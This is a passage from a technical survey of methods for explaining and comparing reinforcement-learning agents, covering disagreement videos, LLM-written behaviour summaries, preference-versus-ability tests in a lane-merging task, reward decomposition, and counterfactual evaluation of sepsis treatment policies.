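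The Disagreements group also saw more of each agent. Both groups watched two 50-state videos for every pair of agents. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, each agent appeared in only one video. In the Disagreements group, each agent led throughout one video and also acted alone for 25 states in the other. The Disagreements videos were also slower, which gave this group more time to take in each move. A future experiment could easily show both groups the same amount of footage of each agent at the same speed.

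Neither experiment tested whether ranking disagreements by importance helps. A comparison group that watched five disagreements chosen at random would test this. The answer matters to anyone who wants to use the method with agents that have no Q-values to rank by.

The participants were also members of the public who knew the agents only from a few short clips. A developer could watch many more disagreements and would know that an empty lane is unusual. The results are more relevant to car buyers than to developers, although a buyer would have more at stake than the participants, who had 10 cents at stake.

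### Written summaries instead of videos

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, to describe an agent in words. Their program translates everything the agent sees and does into simple sentences, such as "The agent is facing a locked door" and "The agent moves forward." It gives the model the text of 50 runs and prompts it for ten summaries of the agent's behaviour, then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks a summary at a moderate distance from the average of the ten, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the farthest too specific. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer runs. The model summarizes these in parts, then summarizes the summaries.

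The study tested the summaries on three agents in a small grid world where the task is to unlock a door. An agent with a wide field of view succeeded in 93% of runs, a short-sighted agent succeeded in 77%, and an agent that moved at random never succeeded. The final sample was 192 participants, excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed.

Each participant first watched two minutes of one agent's behaviour and then rated both a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. Most participants (75.5%) preferred the written summary. The average preference score was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the text.

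The next task measured what people had understood. For each of three agents, participants received a written or video summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary. The success rates for text and video did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and neither format consistently scored higher. However, participants who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent than those who watched the video (p = 0.0008).

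According to the abstract of the 2025 version, the written summaries "match or surpass" the videos in this task, but the results give no good evidence that the summaries surpass the videos. The task also differed between the groups, since one matched a text to a video and the other matched two videos. Someone can match two videos by noticing that the agent turns in circles in both, without understanding what it is trying to do.

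Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. This calls for caution because the language model was given only descriptions of the agent's behaviour, so the reasons it gave were guesses. Admoni and colleagues also asked researchers experienced in reinforcement learning to check the summaries. The average precision was 0.84, where a fully supported point counts as 1 and a partly supported one as 0.5. Every expert who reviewed one of the summaries rejected its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls.

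The study did not ask anyone to choose between two agents, and Admoni and colleagues list written comparisons as future work. One could give a language model the pairs of paths that Disagreements finds and have it describe how they differ. These experiments suggest that asking people whether they like the descriptions would be a poor way to evaluate them. In Frogger, Disagreements improved people's choices but not their satisfaction. People much preferred the written summaries to videos, but the summaries did not make them measurably more accurate.

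### Ranking six agents

A buyer may have more than two agents to choose from. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, gave ten people up to two hours to rank six agents that played a version of noughts and crosses. The board had 36 squares, and a player needed four in a row to win. The researchers trained one agent and made five weaker copies by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They found the true ranking by having each pair play 1,000 games. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games, and the worst won 503.

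Ten participants each ranked six agents. They chose which agents played each other, stepped through the games move by move, and could look at charts of how highly an agent rated each square. Two participants ranked all six agents correctly. Of the 60 placements, 29 were exactly right, compared with about 10 for random guessing, and another 23 were one place off.

Seven people identified the best agent and seven the worst, but only three placed the third-best correctly, and three the fourth-best. These two agents were almost equally good. When they played each other, the third-best won only 526 of 1,000 games. Dodge and colleagues use the term "explanation resolution" for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people see. We can learn little about the resolution of Disagreements from the Frogger experiment, because it had only three agents. Testing a series of agents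 with small, known differences in skill would be more informative.

Participants could either watch many games quickly or study a few closely. The four who watched many games placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, and both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied fewer games closely placed an average of 2 correctly. One of them saw the best agent play only once, in a loss to the third-best, and ranked it third. The best agent loses about 16% of the games between those two. Another participant, who watched 34 games, saw the best agent lose once to the worst but win four other games against it, and ranked all six agents correctly.

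A surprising defeat can mislead people much as the log clip did in Frogger. Disagreements removes some of this luck by starting both agents from the same state, but with five clips, one could still easily be unrepresentative. The results suggest showing people more clips, even if they spend less time on each. The evidence for this is limited because Dodge and colleagues let participants choose their own approach, and the people who watched many games may have been better at the task. Agents with random noise in their networks may also make different mistakes from agents with badly designed rewards.

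Participants also rated both players' skill after every game. The average ratings across all ten people reflected the true order better than their final rankings did. Researchers who show people disagreement clips could also ask for a rating after each clip and average the answers.

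## Differences in preference and in ability: a lane-merging car

People who watch videos of two agents have to infer what each one prefers, and participants in the highway study sometimes got this wrong. Other methods describe the difference in words. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the earliest, in which a user asks why an agent acts one way instead of another. The method turns the question into a second policy and describes how its consequences differ from those of the policy the agent learned.

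### Turning a question into a second policy

In the example, an agent walks across a small grid from the bottom left corner to a goal in the top right. The grid also contains a forest, some traps and a monster, which starts moving towards the agent as soon as the agent enters the dangerous part of the grid. A run ends if the agent steps into a trap or gets next to the monster. Each step carries a small penalty, which is slightly larger on forest tiles. The penalty for traps and the monster is large, and reaching the goal earns a large reward.

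Suppose the agent goes up and then right, and the user asks why it doesn't go right until it hits a wall and then up. A program could simply force the agent along this route. Van der Waa and colleagues instead add a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the Q-values the agent learned, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. Their sum, Q_f, determines the second policy. If the agent's learned Q-values are 6 for up and 4 for right, a bonus of 3 for right raises its value to 7, so the agent goes right.

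The bonus shrinks with distance from the state the user asked about. The program multiplies it by a weight, where d is the distance and σ is a number the developer chooses:

w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

The weight is 1 at the starting point, 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ, so the second policy gradually turns back into the learned one. In the example, suppose σ is 5 tiles and the Q-values stay the same along the way. After four tiles, the bonus has shrunk from 3 to 1.6. Right is then worth 5.6, less than the 6 for up, so the agent goes up. If the wall is more than four tiles away, the answer is about a different route from the one the user had in mind. A larger bonus or a larger σ would fix this.

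The program learns the bonus by giving the agent an artificial reward for the user's actions, but the printed formula for this reward needs correcting. It subtracts the reward for the agent's action from the reward for the user's action, so the bonus becomes a penalty whenever the user's action earns less than the agent's. It also multiplies the result by the bonus's discount factor. Setting that factor to 0 should make the agent follow the user most strictly, but in the formula it removes the bonus.

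### Listing what only one policy reaches

The program then simulates both policies from the current state for a fixed number of steps, using a model of the environment that predicts the most probable next state. Coordinates would mean little to a user, so classifiers translate the states into descriptions such as "next to a wall" and the actions into results such as "in the forest" or "at the goal". A developer marks each result as good or bad.

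The explanation leaves out whatever the two paths have in common. Suppose the learned route passes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the user's route passes through the forest and ends next to the monster. The explanation includes only the goal. It omits the forest because both routes pass through it, and the monster because the learned route doesn't reach it. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer a two-sided version that lists what is unique to each path, which is more useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with the user's route.

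Following only the most probable path can hide a serious risk. Moves in this grid sometimes go wrong. Suppose a route runs beside the monster's area for seven steps, with a 10% chance at each step of slipping into it. The most probable path never enters the area, but the agent would slip in on 52% of runs (1 − 0.9⁷). The paper mentions that one could calculate the probabilities of many paths instead, which would be essential for a car or a medical treatment.

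### Do people want a contrast?

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair helped more, and why. People preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of the next action, and they preferred explanations with plenty of information. The grid is so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may be why people had little use for an explanation of it. The survey measured only what people liked. Some examples gave a contrast and others listed all consequences, but the paper doesn't report which kind people chose.

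Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this directly in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* They asked 51 participants to predict where an agent called Bob would move in a maze, using a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action). The complete trees showed Bob's action in every case. The contrastive trees showed it only where Bob differed from another player, Alice, and otherwise marked his action as the same as hers. Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

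People never did significantly better with the contrastive trees. They answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when the complete tree was the smaller one. Even when the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, people took about equally long with either. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition.

Having to remember Alice's rule probably cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation. That is less of a problem in a Disagreements video, which shows both agents on the screen. Predicting an agent's next move is also a different task from choosing between two agents. But the result is a reason not to assume that contrasts help just because people use them in conversation.

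### Three conditions for a difference in preference

Van der Waa's method answers questions posed by the user, but a buyer comparing two finished cars may not know what to ask. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts from two trained policies and collects their disagreements automatically, as Amitai and Amir do. It then tries to separate ability-based disagreements, which arise because one agent is worse at the task, from preference-based ones, which arise between competent agents with different aims, such as a cautious driver and a fast one.

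Gajcin and colleagues count a disagreement as preference-based only if it meets three conditions:

- Confidence: on average, the agents' confidence in their chosen actions is above 0.8.
- Starting value: the agents' values for the disagreement state differ by less than 0.1.
- Outcome value: A's value for its own outcome and B's value for its own outcome differ by less than 0.1.

The values in the last two conditions are the agents' highest Q-values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

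The confidence condition excludes disagreements in which the agents rate their options almost equally. If car A rates staying at 5.0 and overtaking at 4.9, its choice is weak evidence of its preferences. The starting-value condition excludes states that one agent rates highly and the other rates poorly, since the agents then differ about more than what to do next. The outcome condition is the main test of ability. If both agents rate a state equally, but ten steps later A rates the state it has reached at 0.9 and B rates the one it has reached at 0.3, B has probably made a mistake.

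These conditions work better for the lorry example than the importance score in Disagreements, which was 0 because the cars' preferences cancelled out. Car A values its outcome behind the lorry at 0.9, and car B gives the same value to its outcome in the fast lane. The difference between the two values is 0, so the disagreement meets the outcome condition.

However, the conditions are looser than their descriptions suggest. The confidence condition uses an average, so one agent with a confidence of 1 and another with 0.61 would meet it. The outcome condition requires the two values to be close but doesn't require them to be high. Two bad drivers that both end up in trouble, and both rate their positions as poor, can therefore pass as drivers with different preferences. Because each agent rates only its own outcome, an incompetent agent that overrates its position may pass too.

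### The merging experiment

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road. The agent starts in the centre lane and has to move into the right lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. The agent can slow down and merge behind that car, or speed up and merge in front. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by 10%, turn the steering wheel three degrees either way, or do nothing. It gets 1,000 points for merging, loses 1,000 for crashing and loses 10 for leaving the road.

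The agent also receives a smaller reward at every step, made up of five terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of the right lane | 5 |
| Closeness to the other car | 10 |
| Change from the initial speed | 20 |
| Change from the initial heading | 50 |
| Progress along the road | 0 to 4 |

(The paper's formula adds all five terms, but the first four must count as penalties for the task to make sense.)

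The safe policy had a weight of 0 on progress. For each weight from 1 to 4, the researchers compared a fully trained agent with three others: the safe policy, a second agent with the same rewards and amount of training, and an agent with the same rewards but a tenth of the training. They ran 1,000 episodes for each comparison and let each policy act alone for up to ten steps after a disagreement. The method should find preference-based disagreements only with the safe policy, and only if the fully trained agent drives differently from it.

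| Weight on progress | Compared with | Disagreements | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe policy | 1,490 | 0 |
| 1 | Equal agent | 2,910 | 0 |
| 1 | Undertrained agent | 2,691 | 0 |
| 2 | Safe policy | 2,779 | 182 |
| 2 | Equal agent | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2 | Undertrained agent | 2,001 | 0 |
| 3 | Safe policy | 2,464 | 216 |
| 3 | Equal agent | 1,843 | 0 |
| 3 | Undertrained agent | 2,006 | 0 |
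| 4 | Safe policy | 2,756 | 927 |
| 4 | Equal agent | 2,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Undertrained agent | 3,000 | 0 |

The 0 in the top row is correct. The researchers checked how the agents drove and found that the one with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, just like the safe policy. The agents with weights of 2, 3 and 4 sped up and merged in front.

Disagreements need to be filtered because their number alone can be misleading. The largest total for two fully trained agents, 2,910, came from a pair with identical rewards and equal training. Two cars that both merge behind can disagree just because one turns the wheel a moment earlier. A developer who only counted disagreements would conclude that these two cars differed more than any other pair of fully trained agents.

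The number of preference-based disagreements isn't a good measure of how different two agents are either. All three of the faster agents merged in front, but 7%, 9% and 34% of their disagreements with the safe policy met the conditions. The method is therefore better suited to finding examples of a difference in preference than to measuring its size.

### The confidence threshold depends on the reward scale

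To calculate confidence, Gajcin and colleagues use the softmax function, which turns an agent's Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in action a = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all actions)

Car B's Q-values behind the lorry are 6 for overtaking, 5 for staying and 1 for braking. Its confidence in overtaking is 403 / (403 + 148 + 3) = 0.73. Car A's Q-values are 5 for staying and 4 for overtaking. If its Q-value for braking is also 1, its confidence in staying is 0.72. The average of the two confidences is below 0.8, so the method rejects the disagreement, even though it is a clear case of different preferences.

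If the manufacturer doubles every reward, both cars' Q-values double, and each car still chooses the same actions as before. But their confidence rises to 0.88, so the method accepts the disagreement. The result therefore depends on the scale chosen for the rewards.

Rescaling the Q-values to run from 0 to 1 would remove this dependence, but confidence could then never reach the threshold of 0.8. Confidence is highest when the best action has a value of 1 and the others have 0, which gives e / (e + 4) = 0.40 with five actions and 0.73 with two. Since 1,325 disagreements passed the test in the merging experiment, the researchers must have calculated confidence from the raw Q-values and rescaled them only for the two value conditions.

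With five actions and raw Q-values, confidence exceeds 0.8 if the best action is about 2.8 points ahead of four equally good alternatives. That is a small lead in a task where the reward for merging is 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, merging one step later lowers the discounted reward by 10 points, so an agent could count as almost certain about a choice that only affects whether it merges one step sooner or later. In a task with rewards between 0 and 1, a lead of 2.8 points might never occur. A better measure would be the gap between the two best actions as a share of the agent's range of Q-values, although a single extreme Q-value could still distort it.

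This problem also makes the zeros in the table harder to interpret. Two agents with the same rewards and training should value states similarly, so most of their disagreements should meet both value conditions. The agents may have been nearly indifferent in every disagreement and failed the confidence condition, or their rescaled values may have differed by more than 0.1 for reasons unrelated to ability. The paper doesn't break down the rejections by condition.

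The undertrained agents raise a similar question. An agent that cannot tell which of five actions is best has a confidence of 0.2. Averaging that with a fully confident agent's 1.0 gives 0.6, so the disagreement fails before ability is considered. These agents also never learned a meaningful strategy, so a buyer could reject one without help. A harder and more useful test would compare two agents that differ a little in both ability and preference. The results would then depend heavily on the thresholds, which Gajcin and colleagues set by hand. They leave learning the thresholds automatically to future work.

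### From outcomes to a sentence

The last step describes what each agent prefers. For every preference-based disagreement, the program records the features of both agents' outcomes, such as their speed, and runs a paired t-test on each feature. Suppose the safe car's speeds in four outcomes are 12, 13, 12 and 14, and the fast car's are 17, 18, 18 and 18. The differences are −5, −5, −6 and −4, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The test statistic is

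t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √number of pairs) = −5 / (0.82 / √4) = −12.2

The corresponding p-value is about 0.001, below the threshold of 0.05, so the explanation includes speed. As in Disagreements, comparing outcomes also leaves out differences that disappear by the end of the paths.

A t-test assumes that the pairs are independent, and here they probably weren't. Two comparisons each produced exactly 2,000 disagreements in 1,000 episodes, and another produced exactly 3,000. Every episode starts in the centre lane and the other car never changes speed, so many episodes may have been near-copies. Copying ten distinct disagreements 100 times each makes t about ten times as large without adding any information, so trivial differences become statistically significant.

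According to the finished explanation, the safe policy prefers smaller values of x (the car's position across the road), y (its position along the road), h (its heading) and v (its speed), and a larger value of u (its steering angle). A reader who knows what the variables mean can work out that the safe car ends up slower and further back. But the explanation omits that one policy merges behind the other car and one merges in front of it, which a buyer would want to know. The reader can't infer this, because a car that is further back could still be in front of the other car.

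A developer could use classifiers like those of van der Waa and colleagues to define "behind the other car" as a feature, then compare how often each agent ends up there. Somebody has to choose such features in advance, just as Admoni and colleagues had to write the translation rules for their text summaries by hand. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test their explanations on users.

### Splitting Q-values by reward

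Another way to reveal preferences is to show what an agent expects to gain from each part of its reward. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each part and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the two cars get separate rewards for speed and safety, and cutting in too close costs 20 points for B and 40 for A. It happens on 10% of overtakes. Their Q-values could then break down like this:

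| Car | Action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overtake | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| A | Stay | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | Overtake | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| B | Stay | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both cars estimate that overtaking would gain them 3 points of speed. The gain outweighs the risk for B but not for A. A buyer can see this from the table without computing a softmax or running a t-test.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested such breakdowns with 127 people for the highway simulator and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states drawn at random from the agent's runs. Some watched short videos of these states, and others saw still images with bars for each part of the Q-values. All participants then judged which of two rewards the agent cared about more, or whether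 it was indifferent.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both simulators, however the researchers chose the states. HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than random ones only in Pac-Man. One highway agent earned up to 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With videos alone, 18% of the random-state group and 26% of the HIGHLIGHTS group correctly said it preferred speed. With bars, the figures were 44% and 55%. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given about 33%, so the videos alone may have misled people.

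The test favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because in Pac-Man they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. The method also showed only one agent at a time, and it can't be added to a finished car unless the agent was trained with separate rewards from the start. But unlike the merging study, this one measured whether people understood the agents' preferences.

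### Choosing among many policies

Gajcin and colleagues compare only two policies at a time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps separate scores for aims such as speed and safety, often produces dozens of policies. It also offers a simpler way to separate ability from preference. Suppose policy A scores 6 for speed and 9 for safety, B scores 9 and 7, and C scores 5 and 6. C is worse than A and B on both scores, so nobody who cares about these two aims should choose it. Choosing between A and B is a matter of preference. The policies left after removing those like C form the Pareto front.

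Two policies can be close together on the Pareto front and still act quite differently. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups policies by both scores and behaviour. It represents each policy's behaviour by its five most important states, found with HIGHLIGHTS. A search algorithm then looks for groups whose members are similar in both respects. The algorithm produces several groupings, some based more on scores and others more on behaviour.

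The 12 highway simulator policies examined in detail all avoided collisions, but they differed in how they traded speed against keeping right. Grouping the policies by score gave very different results from grouping them by behaviour, and in most cases the overlap between the two groupings was close to what chance would produce.

For buyers without technical knowledge, Osika and colleagues suggest showing one typical policy from each group. In their own example, however, the algorithm put three fast policies with similar scores together, even in the grouping that balanced scores and behaviour. On video, two of them overtook flexibly, while the third always kept a long way behind the car ahead. A buyer who saw only one of the three would miss this difference. One likely reason for the grouping is that the five states describe the traffic around the car but not the action it takes, so two cars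 that do opposite things in the same five states would look identical to the algorithm.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, use whole runs instead, including the actions, and don't need Q-values. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network condenses each run into three numbers. Averaging these numbers over the 50 runs gives one point per policy. The program arranges the policies in a chain so that neighbours have similar scores. It then flags pairs of neighbours whose points are far apart, so that a person can inspect them.

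They tried this on 160 policies for a simulated one-legged robot. Overall, policies with similar scores behaved similarly, with an agreement of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the program also flagged neighbouring policies that looked clearly different on video, which an overall measure of agreement would have missed. One lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the next stayed more upright and moved smoothly.

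With 80 policies for a two-legged robot, however, the researchers could hardly see any difference between the policies they picked out for inspection. The distances were much smaller there, so a developer has to look at their size as well as their rank. Averaging 50 runs also dilutes anything an agent does only occasionally. The chain contains only 159 of the 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 policies, so it can miss pairs with similar scores that are not next to each other.

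Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the habits that produce a trade-off within one agent. They cut its runs into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments, which might separate a running robot's long leaps from its short strides. They then train a copy of the agent without one group and measure how its scores change. Suppose speed and energy saving matter equally, and removing the leaps lowers the speed score by 20% but raises the energy score by 10%. The trade-off score is |0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.1)| = 0.15. If removing a habit lowers both scores by 20%, the trade-off score is 0, because the habit helps both aims equally.

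This analysis draws a similar distinction between preference and ability, but for habits instead of disagreements. It separates the two cleanly only when the agent's two aims have equal weight. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a habit whose removal lowers both scores by 20% gets a value of 0.1, so it looks like part of a trade-off when it is part of the agent's basic skill. A developer could run the analysis on two agents and compare the habits behind their trade-offs, but would have to train a new copy of the agent for every habit removed.

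Osika and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Mone and colleagues checked their flagged pairs by watching the videos themselves. Neither study shows whether these tools would help a buyer choose among 12 or 160 policies better than a list of scores would.

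## Treatment policies compared with clinicians' decisions

Most of the methods described so far run both agents in a simulator. A hospital that wants to compare a learned treatment policy with its doctors' decisions usually has only records. These contain a patient's condition every few hours, the treatment the doctors chose, and what happened next, but not what another treatment would have done.

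A program can list the states in which the learned policy would have chosen a different treatment from the clinicians. But clinicians don't follow a single policy. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one state, the clinicians' most common treatment accounted for only 161 of 632 decisions. Researchers often treat the most common choice as the clinicians' policy, as *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* does. That study also compared how much the learned policy disagreed with the average clinician to how much clinicians disagreed with each other. This comparison is useful because a policy that departs from the average clinician no more often than other clinicians do isn't unusual.

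Outcomes are harder to compare. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the learned policy would have. Few patients match the policy over many decisions. If doctors choose the policy's treatment half the time, only 1 patient in 1,024 matches it ten times in a row. Another method estimates from the records how patients respond to each treatment, then simulates new patients under the learned policy.

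Both methods can go wrong because doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively. As Ji and colleagues point out, if the data omit how sick the patients were, "never treat anyone" can look like a good policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) measures how much of this problem is in the reward itself, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The raw reward had a correlation of −0.52 with initial stroke severity. Subtracting the outcome expected from the patient's initial condition brought the correlation to −0.05, though this can correct only for what the hospital recorded.

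### Replaying a patient's stay

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) look for the patients whose outcomes the learned policy would have changed most. A doctor can then read those patients' records and judge whether the predicted change is believable.

A single patient can account for the whole average difference between two policies. Suppose a discharge counts as +1 and a death as −1, and the learned policy appears to raise the average reward of four patients by 0.5. If one patient died but is predicted to have been discharged under the learned policy, her gain of 2 points, averaged over the four patients, accounts for the whole increase, so a doctor who doubts that prediction has reason to doubt the average too.

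To make such predictions, Oberst and Sontag use a structural causal model, which treats the next state as a fixed function of three things:

next state = f(state, treatment, U)

U stands for every influence that the model treats as random, such as an unmeasured feature of the patient's body. The program first finds the values of U that fit what happened. It then changes the treatment, keeps those values, and computes the new outcome. The result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to this particular patient under the changed treatment.

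The function f has to turn chance into one of several possible next states. Oberst and Sontag use a construction called Gumbel-max:

1. Take the probability of each next state under the treatment the patient received.
2. For each next state, draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution (most of these numbers lie between −1 and 3) and add it to the logarithm of the probability. The state with the highest total is the one that occurs. Over many draws, each state occurs exactly as often as its probability requires.
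3. Discard every draw in which the winner is not the state that actually followed.
4. For the remaining draws, keep the random numbers but switch to the probabilities under the policy's treatment. The new winner is the counterfactual outcome.

Suppose a patient received drug A and her condition stayed the same, and the learned policy would have given her drug B. This is one draw that fits the record:

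| Next state | Probability with A | Probability with B | Random number | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.81 | 0.11 |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| Worse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

"Unchanged" has the highest total with drug A, which matches the record, and "better" has the highest total with drug B. In other draws that fit the record, she stays the same with either drug. Over many such draws, she gets better with drug B about 30% of the time and stays the same about 70% of the time. A new patient in the same condition would have a 50% chance of getting better with drug B. The chance is lower for this patient because we know that she didn't improve with drug A.

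The program repeats this for every step of the stay. As long as the policy chooses the same treatments as the doctors, the replay matches the record exactly. After the first difference, the replay can diverge from the record, much like the disagreer's path in a simulator.

### What the data cannot settle

In the example, the outcome with drug B cannot be "worse", because the probability of "worse" falls to a third of its previous value while that of "unchanged" falls only to four-fifths. The outcome can switch to another state only if that state's probability has risen relative to the probability of the state that occurred, a property Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability.

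No data can confirm this assumption, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose half of all patients would survive with drug A, and half would survive with drug B. The same patients might survive with either drug, or each drug might save exactly the patients who would die with the other. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because both would show 50% survival in each group. Gumbel-max assumes the first case, because equal probabilities give equal totals. A patient who died with drug A would then also have died with drug B. In the second case, this conclusion is wrong for every patient.

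The assumption affects which patients the program flags, and flagging patients is the purpose of the method. The assumption doesn't affect the average predicted outcome, because the causal models in question all give the same probabilities.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible causal model allows. In a three-state example, Gumbel-max gives one transition a counterfactual probability of 0.65, while compatible models allow anything from 0 to 1. The transition's ordinary probability is 0.6. Lally and colleagues think the counterfactual probability should not exceed this, because the action actually taken could also have led to the same state but did not. Adding this requirement to counterfactual stability leaves 0.6 as the only possible value. However,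 the new requirement is as untestable as counterfactual stability, and a doctor could reasonably reject both.

They also searched for policies that do well under the least favourable causal model. In a sepsis simulator, their policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660 over 100 recorded paths, compared with −85 for policies based on Gumbel-max. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the ranges to cover errors from limited data. These ranges are then used to find the smallest number of changed actions that would have reached a given result even in the worst case. Gumbel-max often gave too small a number, particularly in an aircraft task and one of the grid worlds. A reviewer who relied on it might conclude that one different decision would have prevented a failure when several were needed.

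Ranges like these would improve the list of flagged patients. If a patient's predicted outcome could be anything from certain death to certain discharge, depending on the causal model, the prediction is no reason to prefer the learned policy.

### A sepsis policy that looked too good

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients so they could check its results against the truth. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and the available treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient is discharged when all four measurements are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if at least three are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is 1 for a discharge, −1 for a death, and 0 for a stay that reaches 20 steps without either.

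A near-optimal policy with full information played the part of the doctors, choosing a random alternative 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of its patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the data, and trained a new policy on what was left. They repeated the whole process 100 times, with these average results:

| Policy and method of evaluation | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 0.31 |
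| Learned policy, importance sampling on the training records | 0.61 |
| Learned policy, simulation with the learned model | 0.81 |
| Learned policy, true result | −0.27 |

The learned policy scored well above the doctors on both estimates, but it performed much worse than they did in the simulator. A hospital without a simulator would have only the results in the first three rows of the table.

Replaying the patients gave a similarly optimistic average, but it also showed why the average was optimistic. In one run, Oberst and Sontag replayed each patient five times and took the most common outcome. In 10% of cases, the patient died in the record but was discharged in the replay. In the case they present, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended in a quick discharge. The learned model's data did not include glucose. Patients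 in that data whose other three measurements were normal were usually discharged once treatment stopped, so the model predicted the same for this patient.

The flagged cases are likely to include errors because a learned policy picks the treatment with the highest predicted value, and so tends to pick treatments whose value the model overestimates. The largest predicted improvements are therefore a good place to look for the model's mistakes. In a Disagreements video, by contrast, the simulator has produced both outcomes, so only the agents' valuations can be wrong.

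The test was easier than a real review because Oberst and Sontag already knew what they had hidden, and no clinicians took part. The flagged case also explains only part of the failure, since a reviewer who found the glucose problem and had it fixed would still have had a bad policy. When Oberst and Sontag trained the policy with glucose and diabetes included, the model predicted an average reward of 0.58, but the true result was −0.19. The model then had 1,440 states to learn about instead of 144, and 1,000 patients were probably too few.

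### Reading the notes of real patients

Ji and colleagues tried a simpler review on real data. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018, from the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The policy sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. They simulated new courses from each patient's state instead of replaying the patient with Gumbel-max. This requires no assumption about counterfactuals, but it doesn't use what can be learned about the patient from her later course.

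They selected cases in two ways. First, they looked for states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave. One patient in such a state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her situation, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. According to her notes, she had shown signs of fluid on the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid.

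The policy's recommendation was based on only six patients in that state who had received the treatment, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the recommended treatment had the same true survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so these data are little evidence that it is better.

The second way was to look for patients who died but who the model predicted would survive. One was a man with advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. All five simulated courses ended in survival, two of them after only four hours, although the policy offered no treatment for the cancer. His family and doctors also eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment, while the policy's goal was still survival.

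Two patients can't show how common a problem is, so Ji and colleagues used them to decide what to check in the whole dataset. In the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients left while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the real data. Doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs first. The discrepancy arose partly because the original code, when preparing the data, cut long stays off after 20 steps and added a jump from the last step straight to survival or death. The model therefore learned that critically ill patients sometimes leave suddenly.

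Small samples were also a widespread problem. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87.

### How doctors respond to a disagreement

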